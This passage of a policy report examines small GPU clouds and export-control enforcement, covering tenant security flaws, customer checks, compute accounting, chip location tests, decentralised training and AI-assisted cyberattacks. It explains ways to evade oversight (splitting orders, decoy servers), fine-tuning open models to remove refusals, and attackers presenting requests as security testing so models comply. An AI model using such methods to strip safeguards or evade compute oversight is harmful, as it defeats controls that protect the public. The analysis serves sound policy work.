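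On Vast.ai, the complaint may first reach someone even less able to resolve it. *Verification stages* requires each host to have its own public internet address, because tenants connect directly to the host's machine. A complaint about a gamer's machine would therefore probably go to the gamer's internet provider and then to the gamer, who would have to ask Vast.ai which tenant was responsible. If the machine was interruptible, several tenants could have used it in the same afternoon.

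A host's machine can also lose its verified status because of abuse, which gives the host reasons both to report problems and to keep quiet about them.

Complaints are most likely to stall at a reseller. The reseller is often the first firm in the chain that can identify the tenant, but it also earns money from the tenant and may accept a promise that the problem is fixed. If it hasn't logged who used which address at which minute, it can't identify the tenant. The university may not know that the reseller exists.

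Large clouds involve fewer intermediaries. Google has offered outsiders a form for reporting abuse on its cloud, and Google Cloud tells customers who receive an abuse notice to fix the problem promptly. Runpod takes complaints by email, at an address it changed in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

A complaint process, however good, depends on a victim who can see where the harm came from. A Chinese company training a model on rented GPUs doesn't attack anyone's servers, so no outsider has an internet address to report. Complaints, which can help police find a hacker, are therefore almost no help in enforcing chip controls.

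### What is known about misuse

Bans on mining, malware and fraud indicate what providers worry about, but not how often these happen. Payment fraud is common enough that Runpod pays for specialist software to prevent it. Stripe, the supplier, says the software prevents abuse of promotional credit and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment. Stripe made this claim in a customer success story, so it had no reason to dwell on fraud the software missed.

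Vast.ai claims a six-year record with "no major incidents". It doesn't define a major incident, and because the claim appears on a page about protecting customers' data, it may not cover misuse by customers. The page also gives no figures for complaints, closed accounts or police requests. A transparency report with those figures would be much stronger evidence.

The Chinese-linked rentals described earlier are well documented, but they appear to have been legal and involved larger providers, so they are little help in estimating how often people use small clouds for hacking, fraud or dangerous research. A lack of proven cases doesn't show that misuse is rare, because a provider that doesn't identify tenants or examine their workloads would miss most of it.

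### SemiAnalysis' security tests

Evidence on security is better, because outsiders can test it. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and did lighter tests on many more. They checked for outdated software and faulty settings, and interviewed providers and customers. They used flaws that were already public, some for more than three years, and reported their findings to the providers before publishing.

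Testers often found that one tenant could see or reach another's systems. On one cluster, a standard network tool listed 532 machines and endpoints, with names that revealed other customers. At several providers, the testers broke out of a container by exploiting an Nvidia software flaw from 2025. Each of those containers ran inside a virtual machine, which they didn't try to break out of.

In the worst case, a provider's tenants shared the software that controls the cluster, and some of it was more than two years out of date. In an afternoon, the researchers built an attack that let one tenant run code on another's machines, and they demonstrated it between two accounts they controlled. The provider took months to fix the problem. One of the other tenants served AI models to the public, so an attacker could have read its customers' prompts or altered the answers.

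Together, the tests exposed information about banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI laboratories and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The researchers say they told the provider about the intelligence agency's exposed information immediately, and that the provider fixed the flaw within a week.

The study's title goes further than its data support. Nanos and colleagues describe individual failures but don't report what share of the 25 providers had each one, so their work doesn't establish a failure rate. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these companies. But the researchers confirmed every fix themselves or got written confirmation from the provider, so they are unlikely to have invented or badly misread the flaws.

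Large providers had security problems too. Microsoft's Azure, one of the best-rated clouds, passed all four checks in a comparison where an unnamed lower-rated provider failed all four, but it was also running an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum. Hyperscalers do have more staff to find and fix such faults. Only a handful of the neoclouds had an automated system for tracking newly announced flaws, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often.

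### Why a badly secured provider is a poor enforcer

If one tenant can take over another's machines, the provider can no longer rely on its records to identify who ran a job. A restricted company could break into the account of a university that had passed every ownership check and use the university's GPUs. The provider would see a well-known customer running a normal workload, and if it discovered the problem, it might suspend the university.

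Closing an account may not remove an intruder. Many GPU servers contain a network card with its own processor and operating system, and wiping the server doesn't erase the card's software. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where a tenant could access the card, which could let a removed tenant leave malicious software there for the next one. They recommend reinstalling the card's software between tenants.

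Weak security also makes identity checks riskier for honest customers. A provider that leaks its customers' names might also leak copies of their passports, so any rule that requires providers to collect identity documents should also require them to keep those documents secure.

Outside testing seems to help. When providers ignored SemiAnalysis's researchers or argued with them, SemiAnalysis told the providers' customers and investors, and it says every such case ended well. But few neoclouds encourage this testing. Together was the only one the researchers knew of that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Vast.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* protects good-faith researchers from legal action, but not if they test data centres that Vast.ai doesn't control. Since Vast.ai owns no hardware, the protection doesn't cover many of the machines its tenants use.

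### Should small providers have minimum duties?

Providers have a fair case against heavy checks. Their customers include companies with valuable models and researchers with confidential data, who don't want a host examining their work. Many providers also have few staff and many customers who each spend very little.

The cost of a full ownership check is a good reason not to check every student, but a poor reason to exempt large tenants. Suppose a check takes an hour and costs $50. If a student spends $20 and the platform keeps 15 to 30 per cent, the platform earns only $3 to $6, less than the check costs. For the start-up that paid $387,072 in the earlier example, the same check would cost about 0.01 per cent of the bill.

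The privacy argument is also stronger against inspecting workloads than against tracing a company's ownership, which a provider can do without reading the company's training data. Inspection would be far more intrusive, and probably not very effective, since a provider would struggle to recognise a dangerous model even with full access.

Providers can also point out that few harms have been proven. That argument would be more convincing if they published figures on complaints and suspensions. Competition gives them little reason to investigate customers voluntarily, because a cloud that asks for ownership documents may lose business to one that advertises not asking. A legal minimum for these checks would remove that disadvantage among providers subject to the law.

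The most defensible duties are modest. Providers could keep a log linking each internet address to an account, answer abuse reports by a deadline, install security updates promptly and check who owns any tenant that wants more than a set number of GPUs. Most of this is good practice for any hosting company. The ownership check is the weakest of the four because a tenant can split its order between providers.

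## Tracking customers and compute across many providers

To catch a tenant that splits its order between providers, somebody has to recognise that the accounts belong to one customer and then add up the compute. Researchers have proposed identity checks and usage reports for this purpose. They have also developed tests of a chip's location and model, but those tests don't reveal who is using it.

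### Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers

Egan and Heim (2023) based their proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* on US banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers, find out who owns them, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to do the same for any customer whose total compute reached a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could keep a running total without looking at anyone's code or data. A provider would get warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

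The power to cut off access was also why they opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of US clouds. A provider can end a rental at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

They expected the scheme to affect few customers, because most would use either far less than the threshold or far more. That is plausible for honest customers, but a customer trying to avoid the checks would stay just below the threshold. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments across days and accounts to stay under the limit, a practice called structuring.

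*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud companies four roles. They protect customers' models from theft (securer), log who used how much compute (record keeper), check customers' identities and some of their claims (verifier), and refuse or cut off customers who break the rules (enforcer).

Providers can already close accounts and keep billing records, but verifying what a customer is doing is harder. Software trained on power and usage data has identified AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers ran most of those workloads themselves, and no one was trying to hide what they were running. Even at that accuracy, a provider would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs.

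### The US proposal for identity checks

The US government proposed a version of these checks in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which includes rented servers, would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the programme had to explain how the company would work out whether a customer's owners were American, what information it would collect and how it would verify it. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* adds that companies would have had to certify their compliance every year.

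The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it, according to the National Law Review. This doesn't match the headquarters test in the chip rules. A large Chinese company with thousands of shareholders may have no 25 per cent owner. A provider could record the executive who controls a Singapore subsidiary without recording that the subsidiary's parent is in Shenzhen.

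The proposal did try to cover the customers of resellers. It defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account to provide the service to someone else. US providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran identity checks, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains. A Malaysian platform that rented GPUs from an American cloud would have had to identify its own customers.

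But a Malaysian company that rents out GPUs it owns isn't reselling an American service, so the proposed rule wouldn't have applied to it. Indosat, Datasection and Aolani were all foreign companies that owned their chips or planned to, so the rule wouldn't have covered their reported deals with Chinese tenants.

Providers and resellers would also have had to report foreign customers who used US services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Mondaq says these companies would have had a year after the rule became final to set up their identity programmes.

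BIS appears never to have finalised the rule, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists as proposed but not enacted. The reports on model training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The identity checks had a separate legal basis, an order Trump issued in January 2021.

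*Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, December 2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was renewing his call for mandatory screening, which suggests that no general duty to screen was yet in force. Microsoft had been asking for one since 2023. It can afford the checks more easily than its smaller competitors can, although the article describes the proposal as aimed at major US providers. A rule limited to them would do little about a customer who splits an order among small providers.

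### Counting a customer's compute

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose "compute provisioning audits", in which each provider works out how much compute it supplied to each large customer. The formula is:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's software achieves. The provider gets the number of chips and how long they were used from its allocation logs and billing records. If it can't measure utilisation, it can assume a standard figure or estimate utilisation from power use. It then adds up the customer's jobs, checks the total against the hours billed, and sends the result to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year.

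The auditors don't exist yet, because BIS has no system for accrediting them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and suggest limiting them to customers who use more than a set number of GPU hours per quarter.

The invented example below shows what separate audits would miss. A rule limits a restricted customer to 10^25 FLOP in six months. The customer rents H100s from three providers, which all assume 40 per cent utilisation. The customer's compute use at provider A is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second per chip × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds × 600 chips, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

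| Provider | H100s | Days | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 90 | 3.7 | 37% |
| B | 400 | 120 | 3.3 | 33% |
| C | 700 | 80 | 3.8 | 38% |
| Total | | | 10.8 | 108% |

The customer has used 8 per cent more compute than the rule allows, but no provider would get even Egan and Heim's 50 per cent warning. Each provider also supplies fewer than the 758 H100s that make up 12 million TPP.

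The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 30 per cent instead of 40, the total is 8.1 × 10^24 and the customer is within the limit. The result also depends on which peak speed each provider uses. An H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so a provider that used the 16-bit figure with the same default utilisation would report half as much compute for the same rental. BIS would need to set both numbers before anyone could compare the reports.

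Twice-yearly reports are also slow. A customer could finish all three rentals in January's reporting period and be gone before BIS received the first figures in July. A customer whose rentals spanned two periods could also stay below the limit in each. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer might partly train a model at one provider and then move it to the next. A high rate could reveal a large training run before any one provider's total looked large.

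Resale also means that several companies would report the same GPU hours. In the earlier order for 64 GPUs, the owner would report the robotics company as its customer, the robotics company would report the platform, and the platform would report the start-up. To avoid counting those hours three times, BIS would need to know which customers were resellers before adding up the reports.

The formula also relies on honest providers, although an auditor could compare their reports with their bills. Counts made securely by the chips themselves would be harder to falsify. Ansari says such counters still need research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into wide use. He says billing records can be used now, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers.

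### Combining records from competing providers

To find the customer in the example, someone has to combine the three totals. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an information-sharing platform for cloud providers, similar to the arrangements banks use to share signs of fraud.

The platform would first have to match the accounts. Suppose the customer rents from A through a Singapore subsidiary, from B through a Hong Kong one and from C under its own name. A search for identical names would find nothing. The platform could match the accounts only if the providers' identity checks were reliable enough to trace all three to the same parent, and if the providers recorded that parent in the same way, for example by its company registration number.

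Providers also don't want to show their customer lists to competitors. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without seeing the rest of each other's lists. Adding up those customers' compute would take another step. Comparing lists in pairs would also be clumsy, because 300 providers make 44,850 pairs. It would be simpler for every provider to send coded customer numbers and compute totals to a central body, but that body would need very good security.

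American competition law may restrict this kind of sharing between rivals. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance, and note that US authorities have already said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause competition problems.

The reporting threshold matters as much as the technology. In the example, a platform would receive no reports if providers reported only customers who use at least half the limit. If they report everyone above a tenth of the limit, a customer has to use more than ten providers to exceed the limit unreported. Lowering the threshold makes it harder to split work among providers but adds more ordinary customers to the database.

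Heim and colleagues argue that splitting is already impractical for the largest models. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. It would be hard to find that many with enough capacity, and hard to train one model across them. The argument is good for a threshold at the frontier, but it applies much less to a limit as low as the one in the example, which the customer could get round with three fairly small providers.

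### Chip location verification

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server in a known location. The server sends a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in the hardware, so another chip can't easily answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A chip that answers in two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back.

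If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in less than 38 milliseconds, it isn't in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least that long. But it could be across the border in Malaysia. A slow reply proves much less, since the owner can add a delay or the network may be congested.

Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of location verification has worked on H100s, and that Nvidia is developing its own. Nvidia's software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Nvidia describes the software as opt-in, so an owner who had moved chips illegally could choose not to install it. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location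 verification for exported advanced chips.

This location check should be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They rate the method as highly effective but describe ways to evade it. An attacker might use unusually fast private connections to make a chip seem closer, or take over one of the trusted servers. The check also can't find chips that are switched off, as some smuggled chips will be while they are stored in a warehouse.

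Visits are also open to deception. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to Supermicro of sending servers to China and setting out non-working replicas with copied serial numbers for an inspection. As a cheaper alternative to visits, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. That would require a register of who owns each chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a global register with customer checks.

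None of these checks would catch the customer in the three-provider example, because all the GPUs could be where their owners said they were.

### Topology certificates

Many rented GPUs, especially gaming cards on marketplaces, don't give tenants access to the hardware keys needed for a check like Nvidia's. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a software-only test for tenants.

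A GPU contains many small processors, 148 of them in a B200, and each takes a slightly different time to fetch data from each part of the memory. The tenant runs a program that times these fetches and maps the delays. It then reduces the map to a short summary and combines it with network measurements and digital fingerprints of the code and settings. The result is a topology certificate, which anyone can check without a GPU.

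The maps were very stable. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the typical delay varied by 0.09 of a clock cycle. The maps also reflect each chip's design. An H200's processors fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side of the memory took 31 cycles longer. A B200 had two groups of 74 and a 30-cycle difference. An older V100 showed no such split, so a provider that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would fail this test.

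Alpay and Alpay report 100 per cent accuracy in telling two individual GPUs apart, but the two were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The result therefore gives no error rate for two chips of the same model, which a tenant would need if a provider swapped one RTX 5090 for another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for telling same-model chips apart. They also tested only five GPUs, too few to estimate how often the test would accept the wrong model.

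For location, the certificate uses the same speed-of-light reasoning as Nvidia's method but relies on public measurement networks:

| Rented machine | Measurement points that responded | Closest estimate | False locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | Roughly the right continent | Wrongly accepted Reykjavik, rejected nine others |
| B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | Rejected all 11 |
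| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | Rejected all 11 |

The false locations were mostly far away, so rejecting them was fairly easy. The researchers discarded one of the 169 responses for the B200 because it was physically impossible. Somebody had probably registered the measurement device at the wrong address.

The link between the two halves of the certificate seems weak. Alpay and Alpay argue that a provider couldn't use a decoy machine in the promised city, because the decoy wouldn't have the right GPU map. But the network test times an answer from the machine's internet connection, not from the GPU. A provider might put a small server in Sofia to answer the network test and forward the tenant's work to a GPU somewhere else, so that the certificate would combine a genuine GPU map with a false location.

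A provider can also refuse to run the test, and Alpay and Alpay accept that hardware-based checks are stronger where they exist. The method could still help an inspector who rents a machine without revealing who they are. But it checks the provider's claims and gives no information about other tenants.

### What each tool needs from a ten-person company

A ten-person provider probably has no compliance department, so the work involved matters as much as the technology.

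| Tool | Work for the provider | Help in finding a customer who splits orders |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Write a programme, trace owners and certify compliance every year | Gives each account an owner to match |
| Compute accounting | Extract billing records and apply a formula twice a year | Gives a total for each account |
| Information sharing | Send customer identifiers and totals to a shared system | Finds the accounts in common and adds them up |
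| Location verification | Update the software and keep the chips connected | None |
| Topology certificates | Let tenants run the test | None |

Compute accounting is the easiest of the three tools that help. A company that bills by the hour already has most of the numbers it needs, and a marketplace could do the calculation for all its hosts, so a gamer with one GPU wouldn't have to report anything. Information sharing should also be manageable if somebody else builds the system.

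Identity checks are the hard part. The January 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer, including a student spending a few dollars. Egan and Heim's threshold would exempt such small customers, and they note that companies placing very large orders usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can ask questions. Automated services can also search company records for hidden owners, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that these services can miss a well-disguised owner if the data is incomplete.

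### Privacy, cost and foreign providers

Usage totals can be sensitive even if nobody reads the customer's code or data. A competitor that learns a laboratory has suddenly rented thousands of GPUs can guess that a new model is coming. This is a good reason for providers to send totals to a regulator or a neutral body instead of to each other, and to report only large customers.

Reports about European customers would raise legal problems too. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country, which could then share some information with the US government.

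Checks on customers who rent hundreds of GPUs should cost a small fraction of what banks spend on preventing financial crime, because far more people have bank accounts. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on this in 2022. Banking also suggests that compute providers may ignore reporting rules that aren't enforced. Regulators didn't enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

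Foreign jurisdiction is a harder problem. The United States can't simply order a Malaysian company to hand over its customer records. If the company wants more chips, Washington could make reporting a condition of the licence, and Heim and colleagues discuss refusing chips to countries that won't join an oversight scheme. But some governments might welcome customers who are trying to avoid reporting. Every government has reasons to stop terrorist financing, but some don't see large AI training runs as a danger.

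A single missing provider can hide a violation. If provider C in the example were in a country that refused to share its records, BIS would see only the totals from A and B, which come to 70 per cent of the limit.

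## What small-scale capacity can do for frontier AI risk

If BIS loses track of a few hundred GPUs, the harm depends on what the tenant does with them. A few hundred H100s would take years to train a frontier model from scratch, but eight are enough to run a very capable open-weight model.

### How long training would take

The length of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP that the chips deliver each second. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, and at 16 bits an H100 has a peak dense speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation it delivers about 396 trillion. The 758 H100s that make up the November 2026 rule's threshold therefore deliver about 3 × 10^17 a second between them, and the time they need for 10^26 FLOP is

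10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 333 million seconds

or about ten and a half years.

| H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 months | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 18 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 758 | 2 days | 13 months | 10½ years |
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 4 weeks | 10 months |

The smallest of these runs is the size of INTELLECT-1, an early model trained over the internet. Ansari explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest run is 10^26 FLOP, which the Diffusion Rule used as its main test for a frontier model.

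Different assumptions change the times but have little effect on the overall conclusion. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that a frontier data centre trains in 8-bit at 30 per cent utilisation. Using those assumptions here would cut the ten and a half years to seven. Newer chips don't help a tenant who has to stay under the threshold, because 200 GPUs in GB300 racks reach 12 million TPP but have only two-thirds of the 8-bit speed of 758 H100s.

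The cost of a training run is the same however many chips share the work. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $165 million at $2.35 an hour, the March 2026 rate for a one-year contract. A run the size of INTELLECT-1 would cost about $100,000. A developer with $165 million has little reason to spend it over ten years on 758 chips, because the model would be obsolete long before training finished.

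Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models of their generation each took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Ten thousand H100s could do that much computation in about two months, but they would need several years to match the training compute of the largest models of 2025.

Frontier laboratories also use compute for more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 170 times as much compute as the largest cluster in the table.

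### How distant machines can train one model

In ordinary training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized. Each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their changes before they start the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips may need to exchange updates several times a second, which is why developers usually put them in one building.

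This method is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI calculated that for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, exchanging one set of parameter changes would take about eight days at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for up to 500 batches without contacting the others. Each site then works out how its weights have changed and shares only those changes. The sites combine the changes into one update to the common model and begin again from the result. Exchanging changes once every 500 batches needs one five-hundredth as much communication as exchanging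 them after every batch.

The saving has a price, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their combined changes are less useful than changes made in step. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute: the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for *n* sites is

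1.5^(log₈ *n*)

This comes to about 6 for 10,000 sites, but only 1.6 for 11 sites. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and it may not hold for much larger models.

Even so, it shows that the tenant described earlier, who rents 8,000 H100s at 11 separate sites, could use DiLoCo to match the result of a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 19 months. The same chips would need a year for that run if they were all in one building.

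The connections between the sites would probably be fast enough. If the model has a trillion parameters, the sites send each change as an 8-bit number, and every site has a 10-gigabit-per-second link, sending and receiving the changes would take about 27 minutes. The 8,000 chips would take about 17 hours to process 500 batches as large as DeepSeek V3's, so an exchange every 500 batches would lengthen the run by less than 3 per cent. Nobody has demonstrated the method at anything like this scale, but it weakens the assumption that chips at separate sites are useless for training a large model.

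Developers can reduce the traffic further by rounding the changes to 4 bits, or by sending only the largest ones and saving the rest for later. A version called Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while the chips continue to train. According to Epoch AI, combining this with infrequent exchanges and 4-bit rounding cuts the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training.

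DiLoCo suits small clouds better than home PCs because every site has to hold the whole model. As a rule of thumb, training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes. That is twice the memory of an H100 and almost seven times that of an RTX 4090 gaming card. Pluralis Research avoids this requirement by splitting the model so that each machine holds only some of the layers. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly, but Pluralis found a way to make those results up to 100 times smaller.

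### The largest decentralised runs

All the runs below come from Epoch AI's survey of the field at the end of 2025.

| Run | Developer | Parameters | How the machines shared the work | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Full copies, with an exchange every 100 batches | 6 × 10^22 |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | Each machine held part of the model | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 |
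| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Over Nous's own network, Psyche | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 |
| Covenant 72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Rare exchanges of heavily compressed changes | Still training in December 2025 |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | More than 800 machines produced practice answers | Further training of an existing model |

The figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from a standard approximation that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Ten billion parameters and a trillion tokens give 6 × 10^22 FLOP. During the run, the contributors' machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging their changes to the model.

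INTELLECT-2 was trained differently, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its better answers. Producing the attempts requires very little communication between machines, so scattered machines are well suited to it. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was larger, but Prime Intellect trained it centrally, so it isn't evidence of what scattered machines can do.

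The largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025. The gap in hardware was smaller. Covenant AI's network, Templar, delivered 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about as much as 2,300 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. That many H100s would be three times the 12 million TPP threshold. Templar would have needed three and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP, which one of the largest data centres could do in four days.

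### How far the method could scale

Epoch AI doubts that communication will be the main obstacle. Compressing INTELLECT-1's exchanges further would have allowed a model eight times larger. Because a larger model also needs proportionally more data, compute grows with the square of model size, so this model would have used 64 times as much. Exchanging changes during training could add another factor of four. Together, these improvements would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold and not far below GPT-4's total. The techniques reduce quality somewhat, and nobody has tested all of them together on a large model.

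Finding enough chips is harder. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second, enough for a GPT-4-sized training run in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has attracted around $30 billion of investment in equipment. That sum would buy a gigawatt AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. From this, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

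The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030, because the networks would have to keep adding far more hardware.

That forecast is about volunteers and crypto networks. A company that rents from 11 small clouds can simply pay for compute, without having to persuade strangers to join or worry that some of them will sabotage the model. Epoch AI also points out that frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet because they can build more efficient data centres. A Chinese company that can't legally get a large cluster doesn't have that option, so it might accept a 60 per cent penalty.

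Training across several sites doesn't necessarily involve small providers, though. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects from hyperscalers that train across several of their own clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, so a government could easily find them.

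### Fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards

A tenant who starts with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can skip almost all of this work. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at reading contracts or writing a particular kind of code.

By the same 6-FLOP approximation, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in less than four hours, for about $85 at Runpod's Secure Cloud price of $2.89 per GPU hour.

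Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Updating every weight of that model would take about 1,120 gigabytes, the memory of 14 H100s. A trillion-parameter model would need 200 H100s. Most people avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small number of extra ones, which can fit on a single server.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a model's weights can train it further so that it refuses less often. This needs far less compute than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and skills. To a provider, the job would look much like one from a law firm adapting a model to its own documents.

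### Running an open model as an agent

An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly and connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. The hardware it needs depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which is too much for a server with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) but fits on one with eight H200s (1,128 gigabytes). At 4 bits, they take up about 500 gigabytes and fit on the H100 server, with some room left for the agent's working memory. Smaller models need much less, and some run on one gaming card.

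The next table assumes that such a server produces 2,000 tokens a second in total and that each agent uses 50. Both numbers are illustrative, since real speeds vary a lot with the model and the length of the task.

| H100s | Copies of a trillion-parameter model | Agents working at once | Cost per hour at $2.89 per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 40 | $23 |
| 100 | 12 | 480 | $289 |
| 758 | 94 | 3,760 | $2,191 |
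| 10,000 | 1,250 | 50,000 | $28,900 |

Each copy of the model works independently, so a tenant could rent the 94 servers from 94 different providers with almost no loss of performance. Runpod's default spending limit of $80 an hour would be enough to rent three of them.

A given model can also become more capable by using more compute to think for longer or to make many attempts and combine them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this "inference gain". They cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that used one of these techniques to perform on a par with OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

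Better tools and instructions help too, and people can copy them freely once somebody has worked them out. But a weak model with a lot of time to think won't match a much stronger one at everything. Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still matters.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Criminals and state-backed hackers already use open models as agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a program use a model running on someone else's computers, and these resellers sell that access without permission.

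Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention, is a program for testing computer security that attackers adopted. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes some intrusions that went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Artex has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. In the attacker-controlled copies that investigators analysed, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common, partly because they were cheap and did not visibly resist requests that attackers presented as security testing. Those attackers did not need to rent GPUs to remove the models' safeguards by fine-tuning.

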